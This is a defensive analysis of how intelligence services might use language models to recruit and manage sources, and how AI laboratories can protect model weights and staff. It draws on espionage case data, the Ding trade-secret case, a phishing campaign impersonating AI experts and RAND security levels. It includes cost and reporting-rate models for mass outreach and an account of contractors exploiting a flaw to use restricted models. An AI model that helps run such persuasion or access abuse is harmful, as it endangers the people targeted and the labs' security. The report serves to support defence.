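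Language models may also help check a recruit's reports by comparing them with each other and with what the service already knows. A service can put the same question to several people, as Yeo's Chinese contacts did with him and their other recruits, though this works less well if the recruits all get their answers from similar models. Mulligan cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory by analysing their faces and eye movements, but expects it to do worse in the field.

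The size of the drop in accuracy matters a great deal when most recruits are lying. If 100 of 1,000 recruits are honest, a test that is right 98 per cent of the time passes 98 honest people and 18 liars, so about 84 per cent of those who pass are honest. A test that is right 80 per cent of the time passes 80 honest people and 180 liars, so only about 31 per cent are honest. Such a test also requires a view of the recruit's face, and most people who write for fake consultancies show theirs only at an interview, if at all.

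### What a lasting source needs

A person who risks prison usually wants to know who they are dealing with. SCSP writes that such a source may have a strong need for direct contact with an officer, which encrypted apps cannot meet. It also warns that people who learn they took the risk because of conversations with a machine will probably stop cooperating. It says an ethical service also trains its sources, avoids pushing them too far, and gets them or their families out of the country when they risk exposure. Software could give security advice, look for signs of stress and suggest better questions, but it cannot physically get people out.

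The fullest public record of how spies work is a US defence department database of 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) reports that meetings in person made up 57 per cent of the known methods of passing information among those who began between 1990 and 2015, compared with 63 per cent among those who began before 1980. Both figures are probably too high, because the database has no separate category for email. Some of the later meetings were FBI stings. Even so, the telephone, the next most common method in the later group, accounted for only 14 per cent.

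One case in Herbig's study resembles the fake consultancies but depended on a friend. In the late 1990s James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer in Louisiana who was trying to start a consulting business, met Tai Shen Kuo at his country club. Kuo, a businessman born in Taiwan, suggested that Fondren write opinion papers for a contact in China. Fondren wrote about 30 of them by 2008, for $800 to $1,500 each, and Kuo took him to China to play golf with the client. At first Fondren also exchanged dozens of emails with the client. In 2001 he took a senior post in the Washington office of US Pacific Command and regained his top-secret clearance. Once he had secrets to sell, he stopped emailing the client and dealt only with Kuo.

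Kuo had spent years making friends in business and government, and a service cannot recruit many people like him. Software could have found Fondren and commissioned the first papers, but it is less clear that a client he had never met could have kept him working for 11 years.

Long careers seem to be getting rarer. Of the Americans who began spying before 1980, 37 per cent continued for five years or more, compared with 18 per cent of those who began after 1989. Herbig calls this heartening, but part of the fall may be misleading because the database leaves out spies who haven't been caught, and a skilled spy who began in 2005 may still be at work.

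Many tasks do not need a lasting source. Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* describes a Swedish Defence Research Agency study of 70 people whom European courts convicted of spying between 2008 and 2024, 47 of them linked to Russia. Taking photographs was the most common way of gathering information, Nordic Defence Sector reports, and some acted only once. Like the errands on Telegram, such work needs little patient handling.

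### Volunteers

Most known American spies did not need a recruiter. Herbig could establish how 207 of the 209 began. Of those, 120 (58 per cent) volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited 57 (28 per cent), and family members or friends brought in the other 30.

| Spying began | Volunteered | Recruited by a foreign service | Recruited by family or friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 34 (51%) | 26 (39%) | 7 (10%) |
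| 1980–1989 | 47 (64%) | 15 (20%) | 12 (16%) |
| 1990–2015 | 39 (59%) | 16 (24%) | 11 (17%) |
| All years | 120 (58%) | 57 (28%) | 30 (14%) |

Cheap outreach mainly affects the third column. If foreign services had recruited twice as many people and nothing else had changed, there would have been 264 known spies instead of 207, an increase of 28 per cent. If they had recruited ten times as many, there would have been 720, about three and a half times the actual number. If the past is a guide, outreach would have to improve enormously before it dominated the total.

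The historical data may understate recruitment. Volunteers have to contact a foreign government, and the FBI watches embassy entrances and poses as foreign buyers, so it probably catches volunteers more often than recruits. In the 1980s, when many young servicemen tried to sell secrets, the authorities intercepted 39 per cent of offenders before they had passed anything on. The data stop in 2015, before the Mallory and Schultz cases, and about a fifth of the offences in the most recent group were leaks, breaches of export law or other offences outside classic espionage.

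The distinction between volunteers and recruits is also less clear than it was. Someone who answers a fake consultancy's advert makes the first move without intending to spy. Dylan Earl, who found his Russian recruiters by joining a Wagner chat, is another borderline case.

Some insiders still offer secrets without being recruited. In early 2025 Laatsch, who worked on the US Defense Intelligence Agency's programme for detecting insider threats, emailed a foreign entity and offered it classified information because he objected to the American administration. According to ClearanceJobs, he attached pictures of two government identity cards, with his name and photograph removed, and the FBI traced them to him. A briefing about fake recruiters would not have stopped him, because he made the first approach himself.

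Software might still help a service accept more volunteers, each of whom takes up an officer's time and may be a fraud or a trap. Cunliffe cites Russian media claims from 2016 that two fraudsters had emailed the CIA fake military secrets and strung its officers along. Until recently the CIA's website asked Russian citizens not to use its contact form. Mulligan suggests letting an AI system handle the first conversation with volunteers, so that officers meet only the promising ones. A service that did this could answer everyone who wrote, but it would also hear from more fabricators, who can use language models too.

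### What each extra message gives away

Every approach gives the recipient a chance to tell somebody. If a share *r* of people would report an approach and a recruiter approaches *N* of them, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*

The formula starts with the chance that everyone stays silent. With a reporting rate of 1 per cent, each person has a 99 per cent chance of saying nothing. The chance that all 20 people in a small operation stay silent is therefore 82 per cent (0.99 to the power of 20), which leaves an 18 per cent chance of at least one report. With 300 people, the chance of at least one report is 95 per cent.

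| Reporting rate | 20 approaches | 300 approaches | 3,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 18% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 64% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The 1 per cent reporting rate is an assumption, because intelligence agencies do not publish how many people report fake recruiters. The share is surely much lower than for obvious phishing, since most people who get a pleasant job offer see nothing to report. The formula also treats each person's decision to report as independent, but colleagues who have had the same security briefing may all report or all stay silent. In that case, the chance of at least one report is lower than the table shows.

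The risk of being reported is more worrying for the spy when compared with the chance of recruiting someone. The cost example produced one recruit for every 1,000 people approached. If 1 per cent of them reported the approach, there would be ten reports. Someone who approached 300 people would then have about a 26 per cent chance of getting a recruit and a 95 per cent chance of being reported at least once. Software does not change the ratio of reports to recruits unless its messages persuade more people or alarm fewer. The experiment by Francia and colleagues suggests they might well alarm fewer.

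A single report also does limited damage if it exposes only one persona. When recruiters use many names and front companies, it is hard to see that two reports concern the same operation. Suppose that a service approaches 20 people at each of 15 companies under different names, and that each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the approach. Any one company has an 82 per cent chance of receiving no report, but there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the 15 receives one. If that company treats the report as an isolated nuisance, the other 14 learn nothing. If the companies share reports, each is as likely to be warned as if the recruiter had approached 300 of its own staff.

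Different personas may also share a web host, a payment account or a telephone number. The FBI seized 13 fake consulting websites together in June 2026. Software adds another weakness, because it needs a record of every conversation to continue it. SCSP considers the worst case for an American system to be an adversary breaking in and seeing whom it is talking to. A rival service that ran thousands of conversations from one system would face the same danger, and investigators who got in could find far more than the 40 suspects in the Li case.

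Some states may not care if their outreach is exposed. A government that has already denied everything loses little when another fake consultancy appears in the newspapers. Nor does losing a recruit always matter to them. The Swedish Security Service says of disposable recruits that "often nobody cares" what happens to them after the job. These recruits know so little that police learn little about the wider operation from arresting them, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Sweden’s SÄPO Reports that Russia is Evolving Sabotage Tactics*.

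A service has more reason to worry about being reported when its targets are a small group of people with rare access. If 1 per cent of recipients reported the approach, writing to 3,000 such people would produce about 30 reports. Their employers could then warn everyone else and look more closely at who has been copying what. If the service already had a source in one of those companies, it would put that person at risk to find another. A service with nobody inside has less to lose, so the most conspicuous campaigns may come from the services that have had the least success at recruiting.

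## What AI lab staff hold, and who might approach them

An AI laboratory, meaning a company that builds the most advanced models, has a few employees with rare access and many more who each know something useful. The two groups need separate estimates, because a friendly stranger can learn a good deal from the larger group over a video call, but nobody can pass on model weights by talking.

### What there is to take

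Mulligan lists the AI subjects that American case officers should listen for. Laboratory staff know about several of them, including how the newest models perform, how companies protect those models, where new training data comes from, and incidents in which people lost control of a system. Foreign services presumably want the same information from American laboratories. The inventory below is for a typical laboratory. Companies divide up access differently, so a security team would have to correct the middle column for its own company.

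| What a recruiter could want | Who can usually reach it | How it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Some infrastructure and security engineers, researchers who run the models, perhaps a cloud provider's staff | One successful copy by someone with system access |
| Training methods | Researchers and engineers, and former staff from memory | The main ideas in one conversation, the details only in files |
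| Unreleased results | Researchers, outside testers, launch and press staff | One conversation, then again for each new result |
| Credentials | Everyone with an account, including contractors | One message or one false login page |
| Security arrangements | Security and IT support staff, office managers, suppliers | Small pieces, in conversations with many people |
| Policy plans | Policy and legal staff, executives, outside advisers | One conversation for a plan, repeated contact to follow changes |

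A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each fills a terabyte, which somebody has to move off the company's systems.

Researchers can carry training methods out of a laboratory in their heads. In an hour, a researcher can explain which approach worked and which others failed after months of work, and a rival may value the list of failures as much as the success. Reproducing the work requires far more detail. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whose case follows, took more than 2,000 pages. At 400 words a page, they would take about 90 hours to read aloud.

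Unreleased results lose most of their value once published, and policy plans go out of date, so an intelligence service that wants a steady supply needs a source who stays at the lab. A stolen login works until someone cancels it, and it lets the service use an employee's access without recruiting the employee.

Former staff still remember what they worked on after they lose access to a lab's systems. They may no longer get security briefings, and many are free to take consulting work. Genuine "expert network" firms pay specialists to spend an hour on the phone with investors, so an offer of a paid conversation is not in itself a warning sign. Contractors who write or grade training examples have little access to systems, but they can describe what a lab is trying to teach its next model.

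Outsiders can copy some of a lab's work without an insider's help. The White House has accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, reduces a rival's need for a source who can describe a model's abilities, but it reveals nothing about the lab's security or plans.

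### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he used his work access to copy confidential material to a personal cloud account, starting on 21 May 2022, and uploaded more than 1,000 files within a year. The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Model weights were not among the seven categories of trade secret in the charges.

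Google had many of the usual protections. It restricted these secrets to staff who needed them, logged what employees did on its network, monitored some transfers and trained everyone to protect trade secrets. Ding had access because he needed the files for his work. He also pasted their contents into a notes app before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

Google noticed only in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. Google found the earlier uploads at the end of the month, after learning that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a start-up. A colleague had scanned his badge at the office on three days when he was abroad.

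No intelligence service is known to have recruited Ding. On 13 June 2022, about three weeks after the first upload, he began receiving emails from the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, which showed that the chief executive had offered him the post of chief technology officer. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, the company was already courting Ding when the thefts began. Ding accepted the offer. From about December 2022 he joined meetings in China to raise money for Rongshu, and he never told Google about his role.

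Money does not explain much. Rongshu offered 100,000 yuan a month, or about $178,000 a year, before bonus and stock, which was probably not a big pay rise for a Google engineer in California. The title may have mattered more. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company, Zhisuan, and he later applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai. In one document, Zhisuan wrote of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

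On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government, but let the theft convictions stand.

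The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing. The US government nevertheless imposed sanctions on 19 October on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, which had backed it, and three related entities, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

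It is unclear how much anyone gained from the files. Prosecutors said Ding took them to build an AI start-up in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence he had forwarded the files to anyone. His lawyers called the files personal notes. Ding could have pitched a copy of Google's platform to investors partly from memory, which no control on files would have prevented.

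Automated outreach would probably have made little difference to Ding, who started copying files before the first email that prosecutors cite. His case is more useful for showing who else might approach laboratory staff. A start-up founder or investor can offer a senior title and a share in a company, which a fake consultancy that pays per report can't match. These offers are usually legal, and few employees would think to report one.

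There seems to be no public case yet of an intelligence service recruiting an AI lab employee through an online approach, and the official warnings of 2025 and 2026 are mostly about government and defence staff. This is only mildly reassuring, because a lab employee recruited in 2025 might not appear in court until 2028.

### Fewer than ten targets

The approaches that came closest to the AI labs in 2026 were attempts to steal passwords. The security company Proofpoint uses the name TA419 for a hacking group it considers aligned with China. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a February email in which the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an AI policy analyst at an American think tank for feedback on the military use of Claude.

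Starting in July, the group impersonated a former State Department economist and Lynne Parker, a former senior White House technology official. The emails invited experts to join a fictitious policy panel or to help with a Senate report on AI export controls. Only later messages carried malicious files or tried to get the recipient's password. The hackers wanted Microsoft 365 accounts, according to Mascellino's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (2026). These accounts usually hold a person's email and often their documents.

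Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets. One was Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). Proofpoint concluded that the group was interested in how the United States makes AI policy rather than in stealing technology. There may have been more targets, because Proofpoint sees mainly its own customers' mail, but the emails were clearly not a mass mailing.

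Impersonating a real person works best on a small scale, because that person can deny having written. If one recipient in ten checks with the real Lynne Parker, ten emails have a 65 per cent chance of exposing the trick, and 100 are almost certain to. If the sender poses as an invented consultant, there is no real person for a suspicious recipient to ask.

Some inboxes are also valuable enough to justify the effort. i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, charged China's security ministries about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. At $44 an hour, $10,000 pays for about 230 hours of work on one person. A state that wants ten particular inboxes could always afford to have people write the emails. TA419's campaign is evidence that cheap software will not turn all espionage into mass mailing.

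Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) reports that other attackers used Anthropic's name in emails sent to people at more than 2,000 organisations between 20 and 22 April 2026. The emails claimed that the recipient's Claude account had broken the rules. These attackers could use almost any Claude account, whereas TA419 wanted the correspondence of a few individuals.

TA419 emailed people outside the laboratories, but its emails still matter to the laboratories because policy analysts correspond with their staff. A hacker who gets into an analyst's inbox may be able to read a laboratory's unpublished plans. The hacker could also join a real conversation from the analyst's address, which a laboratory employee would have little reason to distrust.

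### Easy to find, expensive to buy

AI researchers are unusually easy to identify. They sign their papers, some model reports list contributors by team, and many researchers describe their current projects at conferences or on networking sites. Software can compile this into a fairly good map of who works on what. The map is worst for the engineers who manage storage and access. They matter most to anyone trying to steal model weights, but they rarely publish.

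Genuine recruiters write to many of these people constantly, so a fake message attracts less attention and staff have less reason to report it. It is also less likely to get an answer, so the low reply rate of 2 per cent probably fits senior researchers best. The danger comes when a researcher wants to change jobs, because interviewers are expected to ask about past work and candidates want to impress them. A researcher might reveal more in an hour-long interview than in a paid report.

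Money is a weaker motive at AI labs than in the cases involving soldiers and officials. Schultz's $42,000, spread over nearly two years, would hardly interest a well-paid researcher whose company shares may be worth far more. But high earners also get into debt, and many contractors and support staff earn ordinary wages and hold useful credentials. For model weights, an intelligence service could offer millions of dollars and still spend much less than it would on training a comparable model. High pay protects a lab better against the fees that fake consultancies usually offer than against a bribe that large.

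Doubts about the work are a more distinctive motive. Mulligan, advising American officers on recruiting foreigners, writes that many potential sources in AI are conflicted about what they do, partly because they are unsure what dangers the technology may bring. Some may want the West to stay ahead of China. Others think AI could destroy humanity and care little about that competition, and they will want to hear that only the United States can develop AI with care.

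A foreign service could adapt this appeal for worried staff at an American laboratory without mentioning a government. Someone who believes the information is going to a campaign group or a journalist may feel a public duty to pass it on. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversation mostly moved people who already agreed, and laboratories employ many people who already worry about AI. Such motives can last for years, as Montes's did.

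Doubt is still a very poor sign of disloyalty. Worried employees can argue with their managers, resign or speak publicly, and a laboratory that suspected them all would be wrong about nearly every one. Nationality is no better a guide, even though a hostile state may pressure relatives within its reach, as the operator in the Syrian case apparently hoped to do. Mallory, Schultz and Laatsch were all Americans who had held security clearances.

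### One laboratory in numbers

The earlier estimates give a rough idea of the risk to a single laboratory. Suppose it has 2,000 employees, 1,000 contractors and 1,000 former staff, and a recruiter writes once to all 4,000. If 5 per cent reply, 200 people answer. If half of them keep talking, and 5 per cent of those let something slip or write a paid report, the recruiter gets information from five people. At the low reply rate of 2 per cent, the recruiter gets it from two people, and at the high rate of 20 per cent, from 20.

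Knowing theft is much rarer. If one in 10,000 of the people approached agrees to it, the expected number of witting sources among the 4,000 is 0.4, which means about a one-in-three chance of at least one. If 100 of the 4,000 can copy the weights, the chance that at least one of those 100 agrees is about 1 per cent. The one-in-10,000 rate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, so that chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to nearly 10 per cent. The rate is an average for people approached on all kinds of subjects, and the motives particular to AI staff could raise or lower it.

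At the prices used earlier, a service would spend only about $12,500 to approach those 100 people by hand, so cost has never protected them, just as it never protected the 3,000 specialists in the cost model. Software makes more difference for the other 3,900, who would cost nearly $490,000 to approach by hand and about $2,100 by software. If 1 per cent of all 4,000 reported the message, the laboratory would receive 40 reports, provided its contractors and former staff knew whom to tell.

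## Protecting the staff: measures in order

A laboratory should first spend money on limiting what any one person can take. With forty reports of fake recruiters, it would know that somebody was trying to recruit its staff, but the reports would not stop an engineer who had already agreed to spy. Access limits work against every insider, including those no recruiter ever wrote to. In Herbig's data, 72 per cent of known American spies began without a foreign service recruiting them.

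### Limit what one person can take

Defences are usually measured against the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with about 30 experts. Each level corresponds to an attacker that the defences should be able to stop. The levels are expert judgement, and nobody has counted the thefts that a given measure prevented.

| Level | Attacker | Budget | Protection against insiders |
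|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur, several days | $1,000 | None aimed at them |
| 2 | One professional, several weeks | $10,000 | None aimed at them |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months; or an employee | $1 million | More than one person approves sensitive access; software hinders copying |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, with a state's resources | $10 million | Hardware limits how fast data can leave; occasional integrity tests of staff |
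| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, with a state's resources | $1 billion | Everyone works under supervision; weights sit on an isolated network |

Level 3 covers employees who act on their own, such as a disgruntled engineer. Level 4 is the first to cover state operations, including employees backed by an intelligence service. In 2024 RAND judged that no laboratory could yet reach level 5.

Cheap outreach fits this scale poorly. On the earlier estimates, approaching 4,000 people by software costs about $2,100, which a level 2 attacker could afford. If the right person agreed, that attacker would gain a level 3 insider. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended the scale to training methods and asked 20 experts how feasible each kind of theft was. The experts rated recruiting and deceiving people as highly feasible for attackers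 at every level, although only three of the 20 specialised in human intelligence.

At level 3, the weights are stored in a few central places. Staff use software that lets them run and test a model but makes it hard to copy, and more than one person has to approve sensitive access. The earlier estimate was a 1 per cent chance that at least one of 100 people with access would agree to steal the weights. If copying the weights takes two people, the chance that at least two of the 100 would agree is about one in 20,000.

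That assumes approvers read what they approve. If they approve one request in ten without reading it, the chance of a theft rises 20-fold to about 0.1 per cent, and a patient thief can ask more than once. The security team should therefore review refused requests as well as granted ones. The calculation also assumes that the two people decide independently, but Korbein Schultz and his client discussed bringing in a friend.

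RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Cutting access from 100 people to 20 would lower the chance of a willing thief from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Good software for using the weights partly eases the disagreement, because a researcher who can run every experiment without touching the file has less reason to want access to it.

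Experts also disagreed about limits on how fast data can leave. Some called them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to normal work. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte of model weights takes more than 11 days to copy, which gives somebody time to notice. That speed is enough to send a chatbot's answers to a couple of thousand people at once, but a team that moves experimental models between machines may need hundreds of times more.

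Logging matters less than what the company does with the logs. Google had logs but took about 19 months to notice Linwei Ding's uploads. One inexpensive alarm is a decoy, such as a file of fake model weights that no honest employee has any reason to open.

Training methods are harder to protect because people carry them in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how a colleague's new training recipe depends on it. In a laboratory without limits on sharing, the colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the colleague's team leader sends her a summary that answers her question. At level 3, the summary passes through a monitored channel, and an unusual pattern of requests sets off an alert. Dr Chen can do her job in all three cases,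 but a recruiter who befriended her could get the recipe only in the first.

Their level 3 also includes controls on copying and pasting, the method Ding used to get Google's files into a notes app. The limits have to cover AI tools as well. An internal coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show employees material they could not open directly, and a recruited source would only have to ask for it.

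### Which insiders the laboratories' commitments cover

Outsiders can rarely tell which level a laboratory has reached. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that this information is not public and that some weights are still stored on researchers' laptops. A laboratory that allowed this would fail level 2 even if insiders posed no threat.

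Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections its models need as they become more dangerous. In October 2024 the company described its plans for a security standard called ASL-3. No employee would keep permanent, high-level access to the model weights. To get temporary access, staff would use a hardware key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval. Anthropic also planned to use fake weights as decoys. It called these descriptions non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place.

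In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore still covered employees who had no such access and could not request it, unless a foreign state had recruited them. Anthropic may well have defences against the excluded groups, but it did not promise that those defences would be enough.

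Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and version 3.0 has a separate part for recommendations to the whole industry. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's own security must now protect against insiders. Its recommendation to the industry goes further, covering everyone up to the chief executive and naming RAND's level 4. But the recommendation is not binding, and Anthropic's summaries of its changes up to May 2026 do not mention whether the policy still excludes state-backed insiders. An assessor should ask every laboratory whether its commitments cover an employee who has access to the model weights and works for a foreign state.

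An incident in 2026 shows both the value and the limits of controlling access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software use a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks. The contractors took no model weights, and Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about the problem, but it learned about it from an outsider's tip.

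### Turn mass outreach into a warning

A single report of a fake recruiter is easy to dismiss, but two that mention the same consultancy, telephone number or payment account suggest a campaign. With *N* approaches and a reporting rate of *r*, as before, the chance of at least two reports is one minus the chance of none and the chance of exactly one:

1 − (1 − *r*)^*N* − *N* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1)

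| Reporting rate | Chance of at least two reports from 300 approaches | Average number of approaches before the second report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 2,000 |
| 1% | 80% | 200 |
| 3% | 99.9% | 67 |

The last column is two divided by the reporting rate. In the imagined laboratory with 4,000 current and former staff and contractors, a recruiter facing a reporting rate of 0.1 per cent could write to half of them before the second report. Few other measures seem likely to help as much as raising that rate to 1 per cent.

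The reports also have to reach the same desk. If half of the people who report an approach tell only their manager, the desk receives reports from 0.5 per cent of those approached, and the chance of it getting at least two falls from 80 to 44 per cent. Whoever staffs the desk needs time to compare names, websites and payment details, and permission to warn staff the same day.

Pooling reports across companies helps even more. In the earlier example of 20 approaches at each of 15 companies, if staff report 1 per cent of approaches, any one company has only about a 2 per cent chance of receiving at least two reports. Together, the companies have about an 80 per cent chance. The laboratories' existing industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, could host such an exchange.

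Staff have to be able to report contact with a recruiter without blame, especially if they have already answered or taken money, because they know the most about the recruiter and have the most to fear. RAND describes how a hostile service can persuade someone to break a small rule, then reveal that the breach was serious and threaten to expose it. That threat is much weaker if employees can admit to the security office that they wrote a paid report and still keep their jobs. The promise can't cover someone who knowingly sold secrets, so the laboratory should say in advance what it excludes.

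According to *A Serious Game for Simulating Cyberattacks to Teach Cybersecurity* (2023), the company experiment in *Phishing in Organizations* showed that employees' reports can be an efficient way to detect phishing in a large organisation. Fake recruiters are harder to detect this way because their messages often arrive in private accounts that the employer cannot see, and friendly messages look harmless.

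A successful reporting scheme can also overload the desk that handles the reports. If 2,000 employees each get two messages a month from genuine recruiters and report 1 per cent of them, the desk receives 40 reports, against three from a hostile campaign of 300 messages. Tripling the reporting rate produces 120 genuine messages and nine hostile ones, which are no easier to sort. Narrowing what staff are asked to report helps more. If they report only offers of paid writing or consulting, and one genuine message in 20 contains such an offer, the 40 reports fall to two. An overloaded desk takes longer to answer each report, and people who never hear back stop reporting, so the two figures to watch are the time taken to reply and the share of reports that get no reply.

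### What training achieves

Most employers rely on training, and the best evidence on it is discouraging. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, which had randomly divided its staff into five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked on the link saw one of several kinds of training page, and in the fifth they saw an error message.

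The trained groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained one. The subject of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 per cent clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31 per cent clicked on one about holiday policy. Staff who had just finished the compulsory annual security course clicked as often as those who were overdue for it. About 10 per cent of employees clicked in the first month, and 56 per cent had clicked at least once by the eighth.

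Ho and colleagues offer two explanations. Only people who clicked received the training, typically about one in ten in any month, and most of them ignored it. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of people completed the lesson. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to click later, but they may already have been more careful people.

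Other experiments support this. *Phishing in Organizations* found that combining phishing exercises with voluntary training made employees more likely to fall for phishing. A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that training had a small benefit, but an email warning people of the consequences of failing again worked just as well. Ho and colleagues think the main benefit comes from the reminder rather than the lesson.

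Nobody seems to have published a test of whether awareness campaigns about fake recruiters change what people do. The phishing results are an imperfect guide because phishing can succeed in one careless second, while recruitment takes weeks, during which a reminder could arrive at any time. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people stopped following a bad adviser once they learned the right answers, which suggests that reminders should be specific. A two-line message naming a cover company that is writing to staff this week probably does more good than an hour's course in January.

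A laboratory can at least measure its own reporting rate by emailing 1,000 employees an invented consulting offer and counting how many report it. The San Diego hospital told its staff that such exercises took place and that the results would not affect their employment. A laboratory should do the same, because otherwise employees may become afraid to use the reporting desk.

Technical safeguards protect against password theft better than training does. HR Dive reports that the hospital researchers recommended two-factor sign-in and password managers that work only on the correct website. Both would help against password thieves such as TA419, but neither protects an employee who enjoys chatting with a stranger.

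### Recruiters, outside work and debts

Few engineers know how to check whether a consultancy exists. A laboratory can do it for them by finding out when the firm registered, when its website first appeared and whether anyone answers at an independently listed number. But many of these messages are job offers, and an employee who is thinking of leaving will not forward one to their employer. That employee is the one a spy recruiter most wants to meet. An outside firm could do the checks instead and tell the laboratory only about the fakes.

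Rules on outside work should make people ask who is paying before they write the first report. The simplest rule is that employees declare the client, the payer and the subject, and the employer answers within a few days. Ding never told Google about his post at Rongshu, and this rule would not have changed that. It is more useful for people who would otherwise take paid consulting work without checking the client. A total ban would be easier to enforce in theory, but people who did small jobs anyway would then have something to hide.

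Former staff are harder to reach. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include formal exit procedures as early as level 2, and consider former employees a risk that even the weakest attackers can exploit. In an employee's last week, a laboratory can review with them which subjects remain confidential, and it can keep the checking service open to them after they leave.

Help with money and grievances addresses the motives for spying, such as the debts of Kevin Mallory and Elimelech Stern. Hardship loans are cheap for a company of this kind. Twenty loans a year of $25,000 each would tie up half a million dollars, most of which would be repaid. An employee who feels cheated of a promotion needs someone outside their chain of command who can review the decision. Neither service should pass names to the security team, or the people who need help will stay away. Nobody has measured how many thefts such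 help prevents, but it is worth offering even if it prevents none.

### The case for and against vetting

Vetting means checking a person's identity, history, finances and contacts before giving them access. It is most clearly justified against impostors such as the North Korean IT workers, and checking the identity of every new employee and contractor is a modest burden. Deeper checks may uncover hidden debts or an undeclared employer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for background screening at level 3 and, at level 5, for restricting the most sensitive methods to people with a government security clearance, or an equivalent check, within a single country's system.

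One argument against relying on clearances is that Montes, Ames, Schultz and Laatsch all passed the checks their jobs required. A check can only assess someone at the time it is done, and debts or grudges often come later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues themselves call clearances an imperfect defence against planted employees.

Vetting also wrongly flags many innocent people. Suppose a check flags 90 per cent of those who would steal and 5 per cent of everyone else. If one person in 10,000 would steal, then among 2,000 employees it flags, on average, about 100 innocent people and 0.18 thieves, or more than 500 innocent people for each thief. The ratio is no better among the 100 employees who can copy the weights, but the check flags only about five of them, so the laboratory can talk to each one, hear an explanation and offer other work if doubts remain. This favours identity checks for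 everyone and deep vetting only for the few with rare access, who should all be asked the same questions and have a right of appeal.

A rule based on one country's clearances would shut out many researchers whom laboratories hired from abroad. Informal suspicion also does damage. Employees with relatives within reach of a hostile state are among the most likely to face pressure, so they have the most to report, but they will keep quiet if they expect the security team to treat them as suspects. A laboratory can check for this by comparing its records of refused access, investigations and staff reports across nationalities. If a group that recruiters are very likely to target sends in fewer reports than everyone else, its members probably don't trust the security team.

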